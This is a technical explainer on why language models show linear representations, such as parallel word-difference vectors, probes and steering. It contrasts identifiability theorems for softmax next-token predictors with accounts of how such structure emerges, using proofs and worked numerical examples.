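# Identifiability and emergence as explanations of linear representations in language models

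## What it means for a language model to represent something linearly

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. To compute those probabilities, it turns the text into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Researchers keep finding simple geometry in these vectors. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" tends to run in the same direction as the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", and a flat boundary can separate English text from text in other languages. Researchers call a representation linear when a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, or when a relation corresponds to one fixed linear map.

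Identifiability and emergence concern different questions about this geometry. Identifiability is the statistical study of how far a model's observable behaviour determines what is inside it. Here, the question is whether all models that make the same predictions share a given linear property, or whether some have it and others lack it. Emergence concerns why any trained model has the property at all, and does not refer here to capabilities appearing suddenly as models grow. Answering the first question need not answer the second, since two models that make the same predictions can agree about parallel differences by both lacking them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the ubiquity of linear properties, which it studies, from their origins, which it treats as the subject of *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang,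 Rajendran and colleagues, 2024).

The observation is older than today's models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next word of broadcast news and examined the vectors it learned for its input words. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by a roughly constant offset, so "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars", and "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" was close to "Queen". This arithmetic gave the right word for almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, while guessing would be right for a small fraction of one percent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in cognitive science as early as 1976, in an unrelated sense. They credit Elhage and colleagues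 with popularising it in machine learning in 2022, as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and counted at least three things that people meant by it.

### The next-token predictor

Much of the theory rests on a single formula. Write x for the context, the text so far, and y for a token that might follow. From x the model computes a vector f(x), the embedding of the context. For each token y it also stores a vector g(y) of the same length, the token's unembedding. The score of y after x is the dot product f(x)·g(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

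p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′.

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, fit this form. Marconato and colleagues explain that f(x) is the vector that the last layer produces at the last token of the context, and g(y) is the row of the output matrix that belongs to y. If the output layer also adds a constant to each token's score, appending a 1 to f(x) and that token's constant to g(y) preserves the formula. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same definition.

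"Embedding" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in much of the literature. It excludes both the input word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues studied and vectors from middle layers. Lee and colleagues stress that results derived from the softmax formula cover only the final layer, although many experiments on real models study earlier layers. An argument that applies such a result to a middle layer needs an extra step.

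The formula becomes simpler when one compares two tokens after the same context. Their log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·g(y₁) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

The total Z(x) appears in both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. If f(x)·(g("queen") − g("king")) equals 2, then "queen" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "king". The ratio depends on the two unembeddings only through this dot product. Adding the same vector to every unembedding in the vocabulary shifts all the scores after a given context by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The position of "queen" is therefore meaningful only relative to other unembeddings, which is why so much of the theory concerns differences.

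### Parallel differences, probes and steering

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) sort the uses of "linear representation" into three types, which they call subspace (parallel differences between vectors), measurement (linear probes) and intervention (steering).

Parallel differences are the modern version of the word analogies. For the adjectives above, g("easiest") − g("easy") equals β(g("luckiest") − g("lucky")) for some positive number β. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(x) shows that the log odds of "easiest" against "easy" are β times the log odds of "luckiest" against "lucky" in every context. This is a demanding condition on the model's predictions, because it must hold in contexts about exams, contexts about card games and contexts where none of the four words is likely. The condition does not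 refer to meaning, and Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between random strings of characters could be parallel in the same way.

Real models come close to this definition but don't meet it exactly. Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 27 concepts, such as verb forms, male and female, country and capital, and translations between languages. They defined each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of the other pairs and measured how closely the held-out pair's difference aligned with that average. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the held-out differences aligned with the average much better than differences between random words did. Aligning better than chance is much weaker than the exact proportionality the definition requires.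 The method also needs concepts that have opposites. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is about an animal".

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a context's embedding f(x) by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The result is an estimate of the log odds that the text has some property, such as being in English. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples. Parallel differences provide a probe without any fitting, because the dot product of their shared direction with f(x) already gives the log odds. Park and colleagues computed a direction from French and Spanish word pairs and applied it to passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. It separated the two languages, whereas the male–female direction did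 not. If the French passages used to fit a probe were mostly about men, its weights could reflect gender as well as language, and high accuracy would not reveal this.

Saying that a linear probe can read a concept from a model's vectors is different from saying that the model builds those vectors by adding up directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first property linear accessibility and the second linear representation. Even when a vector is a sum of feature directions, a non-linear decoder can recover measurably more from it than a linear one.

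Steering adds a fixed vector v to f(x) before the model computes its scores. By the formula for log odds, this changes the log odds between any two tokens by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). This holds for every v in every model of the softmax form, so the fact that adding a vector changes the output is not evidence of linear structure. The substantive claim is that a single v shifts the log odds in the same direction for a whole family of pairs (from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman") and doesn't affect unrelated choices, such as whether the next word starts with a capital. This requires v to have a positive dot product with g(y₁) − g(y₀) for each gender pair and a dot product of zero for each capitalisation pair.

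Park and colleagues computed such a vector from their male–female word pairs and added it, at increasing strength, to the embedding of "Long live the". Without it, LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. The capitalised "Queen" ranked first at strength 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 upwards, and "king" was no longer in the top five at 0.4. In a separate plot, the same kind of intervention raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" and barely changed those of "King" against "king", as the definition requires.

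### Relations as linear maps

A direction suits a concept with two values, but relations such as "is the capital of" have many possible answers. An older approach to such relations, described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, technical report 2000, journal version 2001), represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. To apply a relation to a concept, one multiplies the concept's vector by the relation's matrix and finds the concept whose vector is nearest to the result.

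Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, with 0 following 9. The digits can be placed around a circle, 36 degrees apart. "Add 3" is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. They wrote down this solution by hand, then used their method to learn one from 70 of the 90 possible facts. The learned vectors and matrices completed all 90 correctly. The learned circle had the digits in a different order, and "add 3" was a rotation by about 36 degrees, but the answers were the same as in the hand-made version.

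In that system the linearity was there by design, since the method had only matrices with which to express a relation. A language model is under no such restriction, and whether it treats relations in this way is a matter for experiment. To make the question precise, Marconato and colleagues split a text into a context, a query and a reply, as in "Rome", "is the capital of", "Italy". The model has one embedding for the context alone, f(s), and another for the context with the query q attached, f(s,q). Relational linearity holds for q if a single matrix A and a single vector a give

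f(s,q) = A f(s) + a

for every context s, at least in the part of the embedding that affects the scores of the relevant replies. A map of this kind, a matrix multiplication followed by a fixed shift, is called affine. The model is free to run the query through all its layers together with the context. If the equation holds, however, the outcome is one that a fixed affine map could have produced from the context's embedding alone.

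If the query is "Is the text written in English?", the log odds of the reply "yes" against "no" are (A f(s) + a)·(g("yes") − g("no")). This is a weighted sum of the entries of f(s) plus a constant, so it is a linear probe for English, applied to the model's representation of the text without the query.

### Why agreement between models is puzzling

Training adjusts f and g to give high probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. This objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, and many different sets of vectors have the same dot products. For example, doubling every embedding and halving every unembedding leaves the dot products unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, we can replace each f(x) by M f(x) and multiply each g(y) by the inverse of M's transpose, and the two changes cancel in every dot product. The resulting model is distribution-equivalent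 to the first, meaning that it gives every next token the same probability after every context.

This kind of change preserves linear structure. Parallel arrows stay parallel under an invertible matrix, and a probe still works once its weights are adjusted. Lengths and angles, however, can change. The directions for gender and for language may be at right angles in one model and nearly aligned in an equivalent one, so a model's predictions don't determine the ordinary angle between two concepts. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles differently, so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues find it surprising that the ordinary geometry still sometimes tracks meaning. Whether a statement about a representation makes sense thus depends on which changes to the vectors one ignores, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)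 concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, each treating different representations as the same.

Other changes distort the embedding space nonlinearly. Marconato and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). For a context with embedding (f₁, f₂), the three scores are f₁, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Since f₁ appears in all three, it cancels, and the probabilities depend only on f₂. Adding any function to f₁ therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave. Four embeddings that formed a parallelogram may no longer form one after this change. If a linear probe could recover a concept from f₁ in the original model, there may be no linear probe that can recover it in the distorted model, even though the two models make identical predictions.

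The training objective has the same value for both versions, but published experiments repeatedly find the straight one. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all distribution-equivalent models or in none. In their three-token example, embeddings can move in one direction without changing any prediction, and the conditions have to account for such directions.

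## What the identifiability theorems prove, and why they leave emergence open

Suppose two companies separately train language models on the same text, and both models predict it equally well. A researcher finds that in both models, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Identifiability offers an explanation of this agreement that needs no theory of language or training. If models that make the same predictions must have the same linear properties, then when one model that fits the text has this parallel, every other model that fits it does too.

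Researchers can use this explanation to judge when a finding about one model should hold for others, and it applies whatever network computes f. It is also testable, because it implies that the representations of independently trained models should be linear transformations of each other in the last layer, where the softmax formula applies. The theory gives no reason to expect this of earlier layers.

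### Equal predictions make representations linearly related

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic theorem. It compares two distribution-equivalent models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), whose vectors have the same length d. Choose any token y₀ as a reference point and write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀). The dot product f(x)·g₀(y) is then the log odds of y against y₀ after the context x. Equal predictions mean equal log odds, so

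f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every context x and every token y.

The theorem also requires the diversity condition, which says that the embeddings f(x) of all possible contexts span the whole d-dimensional space, and so do the differences g₀(y). Vectors span a space if every vector in it is a weighted sum of them. The three-token model described above fails this condition because its unembedding differences, (0, 1) and (0, −1), lie on one line in a two-dimensional space.

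The proof needs only linear algebra. Diversity guarantees that some d tokens have linearly independent differences g₀(y₁), …, g₀(y_d), meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Make these the columns of a matrix D, and let D′ hold the differences for the same tokens in the other model. For all d tokens at once, the equality of log odds becomes

Dᵀf(x) = D′ᵀf′(x).

The columns of D are independent, so its transpose Dᵀ has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by that inverse gives

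f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ.

M depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. It maps one network's embeddings to the other's, even if the two networks compute them in completely different ways.

M also has an inverse. Diversity again lets us choose d contexts whose embeddings f(x₁), …, f(x_d) are linearly independent. These embeddings equal M f′(x₁), …, M f′(x_d). If M had no inverse, these vectors would all lie in a subspace of dimension less than d, so they could not be linearly independent.

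It remains to relate the unembeddings. Replace f′(x) by M⁻¹f(x) in the equality of log odds:

f(x)·g₀(y) = (M⁻¹f(x))·g₀′(y) = f(x)·(M⁻ᵀg₀′(y)),

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The vectors g₀(y) and M⁻ᵀg₀′(y) therefore have the same dot product with every embedding. Since the embeddings span the space, the two vectors must be equal:

g₀(y) = M⁻ᵀg₀′(y).

It was already clear that changing a model's vectors by an invertible matrix preserves its predictions. The theorem adds that, under the diversity condition, if two models make the same predictions and their vectors have the same dimension, the vectors can't differ in any other way, apart from a constant shift of all the unembeddings. This relation between two models is called linear identifiability. It is easy to confuse with a linear property, such as a pair of parallel differences, which is a fact about one model.

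The proof above follows the version by Marconato and colleagues, which requires diversity in only one of the two models, whereas Roeder and colleagues assumed it in both. Roeder and colleagues also state the second equation for the unembeddings themselves. That can't hold in general, because adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the predictions but is not a linear map. Stating the result for differences between unembeddings removes the problem.

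Roeder and colleagues regard diversity as a mild assumption. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, where d is the number of entries in the model's vectors, and language models usually have vocabularies much larger than d. If the initial weights are random, the differences span the space with probability 1.

Under diversity, the case for identifiability is at its strongest. Suppose a linear probe with weights w and constant b reads some concept from f(x). Because w·f(x) = (Mᵀw)·f′(x), a probe with weights Mᵀw and the same constant gives identical outputs on the other model. This holds for any concept a researcher cares to label, even one with no obvious connection to particular tokens. Relations carry over just as easily. If f(s,q) = A f(s) + a for every context s, then

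f′(s,q) = (M⁻¹AM) f′(s) + M⁻¹a,

which is again one fixed affine map.

These results all assume that the models make exactly equal predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that models with only slightly different predictions can have highly dissimilar representations.

### How closely trained networks follow the theorem

Roeder and colleagues tested whether networks trained on finite data come close to this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is an invertible linear image of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

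In the most controlled experiment, small networks sorted points in a plane into 18 classes using a two-dimensional representation. The labels came from another network of the same design, so a perfect fit was possible. After about 4,000 training steps, the representations of two networks with different random starting weights were nearly linear transformations of each other. In a harder experiment, networks were given the upper part of a small photograph and trained to pick out the matching lower part from a set of alternatives. The linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, and also when the researchers supplied more data or widened the hidden layers from 64 units to 8,192.

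For language, they compared four published sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 2,000 sentences. The last-layer representations were much more strongly correlated across the four models than those of three earlier layers, as the theory predicts. This is a loose test, because the theorem doesn't strictly apply to models that have vectors of different lengths and make different predictions, as these four do.

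### Models of different sizes, and parts that have no effect

Developers choose vectors of different lengths, and some choices may violate diversity. Marconato and colleagues therefore prove a theorem that assumes neither diversity nor equal length. They separate the parts of the vectors that affect predictions from the parts that don't.

The dot product f(x)·g₀(y) ignores any part of an embedding that is perpendicular to all the unembedding differences, and any part of a difference that is perpendicular to all the embeddings. To remove these parts, take the space that the embeddings span and the space that the differences span, and project each onto the other. (Projecting a vector onto a subspace means replacing it by the nearest point in that subspace.) Let U be the projection of the difference space onto the embedding space, and V the projection of the embedding space onto the difference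 space. The paper's own names for these subspaces are M and N, but here M is already a matrix. If P_U and P_V are the projections onto U and V, then

f(x)·g₀(y) = (P_U f(x))·(P_V g₀(y)).

Here is the paper's first example. The embeddings in a three-dimensional model fill the plane of the first and second coordinates, and the unembedding differences fill the plane of the first and third. Projection onto the embedding plane keeps coordinates 1 and 2, and projection onto the difference plane keeps coordinates 1 and 3. Applying both leaves only coordinate 1, so U and V are both the line along the first axis. One can check this directly, since the dot product of (a, b, 0) and (c, 0, e) is ac. (The printed paper has the second projection keeping coordinates 2 and 3. This is a slip, and its answer for U and V is correct.)

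U and V can also be different subspaces. If all embeddings lie along the horizontal axis of a plane and all differences along a diagonal, then U is the horizontal axis and V is the diagonal. But they always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. It is 1 in the example above, although the vectors have three entries.

A model's predictions define a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the log odds of that token against y₀. The effective complexity is the rank of this table, the smallest vector length that could reproduce all its entries as dot products. Distribution-equivalent models have the same table, so they have the same effective complexity, however long their vectors are.

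By the general theorem, two models are distribution-equivalent if and only if they satisfy a relation that Marconato and colleagues call extended linear equivalence. This relation requires the models to have the same effective complexity. It also requires two invertible linear maps, one that takes the projected embeddings P_U′ f′(x) of one model to the projected embeddings P_U f(x) of the other, and one that does the same for the projected differences. Together the two maps must preserve every dot product between an embedding and a difference.

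The proof is similar to the simpler one. It starts from equal log odds, uses enough tokens and contexts to span the relevant spaces, and solves for the maps. The pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible, replaces the inverse where a matrix has none. Comparing ranks then shows that the two models' subspaces have equal dimension. Conversely, equal dot products give equal log odds, which determine the probabilities because probabilities sum to one.

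In the three-token model, U is the line of the second coordinate. The cosine wave that Marconato and colleagues added to f₁ lies entirely outside U, so it changed no prediction. When diversity holds, U and V are the whole space, so for models of equal vector length the general theorem reduces to the simpler one.

### Which linear properties are shared

A shared property is one that all distribution-equivalent models have or none of them do. For parallel differences, Marconato and colleagues derive this from a link between geometry and probability. Two vectors are parallel in V if their projections onto V are proportional. The differences g(y₁) − g(y₀) and g(y₃) − g(y₂) are parallel in V if and only if there is a non-zero number β such that

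log [p(y₁|s) / p(y₀|s)] = β log [p(y₃|s) / p(y₂|s)] for every context s.

A negative β is allowed here, so arrows that point in opposite directions count as parallel.

If two differences u and v are parallel, the formula for log odds implies that their log odds are proportional. The converse is more useful. If the log odds for u are β times those for v in every context s, then f(s)·(u − βv) = 0 for every s, so u − βv is perpendicular to every embedding f(s). Its projection onto V is therefore zero, which means that the projection of u onto V is β times the projection of v.

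The log odds are the same in every equivalent model, so differences that are parallel in V in one model are parallel in the corresponding subspace of every other. The parts of these differences outside V don't affect the log odds and can point in any direction.

Relational linearity needs a more careful definition, because an affine map need only get the relevant part of an embedding right. Let Γ be a subspace of the space that the unembedding differences span, chosen to contain the replies of interest. For a yes-or-no question, Γ could be the line through g("yes") − g("no"). The model linearly represents the query q on Γ if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that

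P_Γ f(s,q) = P_Γ (A f(s) + a) for every context s.

Let Γ_q be the set of all vectors Aᵀv with v in Γ. The predicted reply depends on the context's embedding only along these directions. For the yes-or-no question, Γ_q is the line through Aᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")), which is the weight vector of the corresponding linear probe.

Marconato and colleagues prove that equivalent models share relational linearity if Γ lies in V and Γ_q lies in U. This means that if one model linearly represents q, every equivalent model linearly represents q on the corresponding subspace. Diversity implies both conditions.

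The condition on Γ_q rules out maps that depend on parts of f(s) with no effect on the token right after s. In the three-token model, only the second coordinate affects predictions. Suppose that some query q satisfies f₂(s,q) = f₁(s) for every context s. An affine map can then produce the reply from f(s) by copying the first coordinate into the second. Replacing f₁ by its cube in every embedding changes no predictions, but it makes f₂(s,q) the cube root of the new first coordinate. If f₁ takes more than a few different values, no affine map will in general produce this cube root. The general theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that linearity is preserved for information that a model encodes about a text but doesn't use to predict the next token.

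The link between relational linearity and linear probes also holds beyond yes-or-no questions. If the differences between the possible replies lie in Γ, a linear probe on f(s) reproduces the relative probabilities the model assigns to those replies after the query. The probe's weights for a reply y are Aᵀg(y), and its constant is a·g(y). The probe also reproduces the model's errors, such as identifying Dutch as English.

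Marconato and colleagues define steering in the same framework. A vector v steers the reply to one query without affecting the others if adding v to f(s) changes the relevant part of the affine map's output only for that query. Adding such a vector could change the answer to "Is the previous sentence written in English?" without changing the answer to "Is the previous sentence written in Italian?" Such a vector exists only if the target query's map depends on a direction that is not a combination of the directions used by the other maps.

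The definition also admits trivial cases. If a model gives the same reply to "Whatever follows reply with 42" regardless of the context, relational linearity holds with A equal to zero.

### A worked example

Consider a model with two-dimensional vectors and three contexts, whose embeddings are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). Let the relevant unembedding differences be

- g("king") − g("queen") = (1, 0)
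- g("man") − g("woman") = (2, 0)
- g("roi") − g("king") = (0, 1), where "roi" is French for "king".

The embeddings and the differences both span the plane, so diversity holds. The first three columns of log odds below come from this model, and the last comes from an altered model in which g("man") − g("woman") is (2, −1).

| Embedding | "king" against "queen" | "man" against "woman" | "roi" against "king" | "man" against "woman", altered model |
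|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original model, the log odds of "man" against "woman" are always twice those of "king" against "queen", because the first pair's difference is twice the second's. The matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) re-expresses the model as f′ = M⁻¹f and g′ = Mᵀg. The embeddings become (2, 0), (−2, 1) and (−0.5, 1). The difference between "king" and "queen" becomes (1, 1), and the difference between "man" and "woman" becomes (2, 2). These differences are still parallel, and every number in the first three columns is unchanged. The difference between "roi" and "king" remains (0, 1), but its angle to the difference between "king" and "queen" changes from 90 to 45 degrees, so the two versions of the model share the parallelism but not the right angle.

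In the altered model, the log odds of "man" against "woman" in the three contexts are 4, −3 and 0. Dividing them by the log odds of "king" against "queen" gives 2, 3 and 0. Parallel differences would require the same ratio β in every context, so no equivalent model has them, whatever the length of its vectors.

To see the effect of longer vectors, we can add a third coordinate to the original model. It is 0 in every embedding, 5 in the difference between "king" and "queen", and −7 in the difference between "man" and "woman". The log odds don't change, because the embeddings multiply the new coordinate by zero. But the differences are now (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −7), which are about 153 degrees apart. They are still parallel only within V, which here is the plane of the first two coordinates.

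### What the data decides and what training decides

Suppose a model fits its data exactly, so that its probabilities are those of the text. Every model with these probabilities has the same shared properties, so whether a given property is present depends only on the text, not on which of these models training reached. In the example, the pair "king" and "queen" is parallel to the pair "man" and "woman" if the log odds for the two pairs are proportional in the text. If the text is like the last column of the table, no model that fits it exactly has the parallel.

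The theorems apply both to the original model, whose equivalent models all have the parallel, and to the altered one, whose equivalent models all lack it, so they don't determine which kind of text people write. Identifiability can explain why models agree, but not why they agree on having linear structure rather than lacking it. Explaining a shared property requires explaining why the text has the corresponding regularity. For parallel differences, that means explaining why two pairs of words should have proportional log odds in every context.

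By contrast, the text can't determine whether a model has a property that equivalent models don't share, such as a right angle or a parallel outside V, because models with and without the property fit the text equally well. If trained models regularly have the property, something else must select them from among their equivalents. This could be the training algorithm, the architecture or the chosen vector length. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes existing accounts of emergence as appealing to features of the data distribution, perhaps in combination with the biases of gradient descent, and cites Jiang and colleagues for the combination.

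No real model fits its data exactly, which blurs this division. Marconato and colleagues point out that fixing the dimension of a model's vectors limits the distributions it can express. The softmax formula also gives every string of tokens some probability, although many strings never occur in real text. The paper sets aside the possibility that training stops at a poor solution and assumes that the models being compared have the same vocabulary. When the fit is inexact, the training procedure and the architecture help determine which distribution the model learns, so they can influence even shared properties. In the extreme case of a model with one-dimensional vectors, all non-zero differences between vectors are parallel, whatever the text is like.

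Identifiability also does not explain differences between relations within one model. It implies that each relation is linear in all equivalent models or in none, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome for capitals and the other for, say, composers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why models represent some features linearly and others not.

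### Parallels that the general theorem doesn't guarantee

If identifiability explains the linear structure that researchers keep finding, we would expect only shared properties to be common. Marconato and colleagues examine this idea and find an apparent exception in plots made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often plot word vectors along the first two of these directions, and the plots show parallel arrows between related words.

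The general theorem guarantees parallels only within V. Outside V, the vectors can vary without limit, like the third coordinate in the worked example. If this variation were large in trained models, it would dominate the principal components, and the plots would show it instead of the parallels. When PCA does reveal parallels, Marconato and colleagues infer that the variation is small, but the assumptions of their theorem don't require it to be.

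They offer two possible answers. Developers may happen to choose vector lengths for which diversity holds. Then V is the whole space, which leaves no room for irrelevant variation, and all equivalent models of that vector length share full parallelism. Alternatively, training may have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The architecture could similarly favour some equivalent models.

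Diversity is a plausible assumption for models with large vocabularies, but it can't be the full explanation, because PCA plots can change even when it holds. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the second coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and dividing the second coordinate of every embedding by 1,000 preserves both the predictions and diversity. But the unembeddings now vary almost entirely along the second coordinate, so the parallel differences along the first would be barely visible in a plot.

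Parallels in real models are also only approximate, and stretching can destroy approximate parallels even though it preserves exact ones. The vectors (1, 0.01) and (2, −0.02) are about one degree apart. After the same stretching they are (1, 10) and (2, −20), about 169 degrees apart. The parallels a researcher sees in a plot, or the alignment measured between two differences, therefore depend on a scale that the model's predictions don't determine. Something has to favour models whose scale makes the parallels visible, and under diversity the training algorithm and the architecture are still candidates.

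The theory doesn't cover some of the evidence for the puzzle. One plot that Marconato and colleagues cite comes from work on word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. As Roeder and colleagues note, word2vec applies an extra nonlinear step to its scores and so doesn't fit the softmax formula. Its parallels still need an explanation, but they are not an exception to a theorem about next-token predictors. A stricter test would be to look for parallels in a language model's unembeddings and measure how much of each difference lies outside V.

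Marconato and colleagues present their framework as a guide for such experiments, and *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) investigates relational properties empirically. Marconato and colleagues take no position on whether latent concepts (unobserved variables such as gender or topic) help generate text. They leave a proof of "why and how linear properties emerge, if they do at all" to future work.

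## The view that models recover the concepts behind the text

Writers make choices that a reader can't observe directly, such as which language to use, what topic to discuss, and whether the person described is a man or a woman. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer some of these choices from the context, so its vectors might reflect them. Several theorems develop this idea by comparing a model with an assumed source of the data instead of with another model. They can therefore show that linear structure must be present, whereas the theorems of Marconato and colleagues show only that equivalent models either all have it or all lack it.

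Both groups of theorems are called identifiability theorems. The usage here comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals into their sources. In that field, a hidden variable is identifiable if the data determine it up to some simple transformation. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, point out that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not establish identifiability in this sense.

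### From hidden concepts to log posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply the idea to next-token prediction. They assume that a fixed set of latent concepts lies behind text, each with finitely many values, such as French or English for language. A configuration c gives every concept a value. The source draws a configuration, then uses it to draw a context x and a next token y:

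p(x,y) = Σ_c p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c).

The concepts can depend on each other in any way, and several configurations of them can produce the same text. But the context x and the next word y are independent once the configuration c is fixed, so a context ending in "New" can make "York" more likely only through some concept.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities. Their result concerns the posterior p(c|x), which is the probability of a configuration given the context. By Bayes' rule, every configuration c satisfies

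log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x,y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so the equation still holds if we average the right side over all configurations, with the probabilities p(c|y) as weights. Doing this for y and for a reference token y₀, and subtracting, gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ_c (p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)) log p(c|x) + k − r(x).

Here k depends on the two tokens but not on the context. The remainder r(x) is the average of log p(c|x,y) under the weights p(c|y), minus the corresponding average for y₀. Under the diversity condition, d such equations determine the embedding:

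f(x) = A[log p(c|x)] + b − R(x),

where [log p(c|x)] is a list with one entry for every configuration, A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector and R(x) collects the remainders.

This derivation is exact as long as no probability is zero. Without R(x), the embedding would be an affine function of the log posteriors. But R(x) varies with the context, and Liu and colleagues need three more conditions to make it negligible:

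- Near-invertibility: the context and the next token together almost settle the configuration. The most probable one has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.
- Total variation: half the sum of the absolute differences between p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|. Seeing one of these tokens instead of the other must therefore barely change the probabilities of the configurations. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because one concept can produce many tokens, but they acknowledge that it is hard to verify.
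- Coverage: log p(c|x,y) and log p(c|x,y₀) differ by at most δ for every c, and δ goes to zero.

Each remainder is then at most about 2·TV·|log ε| + δ, where TV is the total variation distance. In the limit this leaves

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b.

The coverage condition turns out to be far too strong. By Bayes' rule, the difference that it bounds is equal to

log [p(y|c)/p(y₀|c)] − log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)].

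The first term is the same in every context, and the second is the log odds of the two tokens after x. If the whole expression stays within δ of zero, these log odds differ by at most 2δ between any two contexts, so they become the same in every context as δ goes to zero. Under diversity, the tokens' log odds determine the embedding, so for fixed unembeddings every context ends up with the same embedding. The approximation holds in that limit only because neither side varies.

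Liu and colleagues say the condition applies to the configurations relevant to the text, but their proof averages over every configuration that could have produced y₀, and the argument above needs only one of them. The proof also has a problem when ε = 0. It includes only the true configuration, whose log probability is zero, although the average generally includes others whose log probability is minus infinity.

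A small example shows how the formula can fail. Suppose the only concept is language and the only tokens are "le" and "the". In French text, "le" is nine times as probable as "the", and in English text the reverse is true.

| Probability that the text is French | Log odds of French against English | Log odds of "le" against "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
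| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

A model with one-dimensional vectors fits these predictions exactly, and its embedding is proportional to the last column. The embedding is not an affine function of the log posteriors, because the log odds of "le" never exceed log 9, or about 2.20, however certain the language becomes. Yet a linear classifier with its boundary at zero perfectly separates text that is probably French from text that is probably English. A linear probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the log-posterior formula fails.

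### From configurations to a direction for each concept

Suppose the formula does hold. It concerns whole configurations, whereas researchers usually look for directions that belong to single concepts. Liu and colleagues bridge this gap by considering two contexts, x₀ and x₁, that differ only in one two-valued concept, such as gender. If each context almost determines its configuration, they argue, the posterior nearly factorises:

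p(c|x) ≈ p(gender|x) · p(all other concepts|x).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the part for the other concepts cancels when one embedding is subtracted from the other. The result is

f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ t·v,

where t is a number that grows with the model's certainty about gender. The vector v is the sum of A's columns for all configurations with "female", minus the sum of its columns for all those with "male". It doesn't depend on the particular pair of contexts, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Adding a multiple of v to an embedding steers the model, and a linear classifier can detect the concept as long as v isn't zero. Liu and colleagues thus derive parallel differences, steering and probing from the single matrix A.

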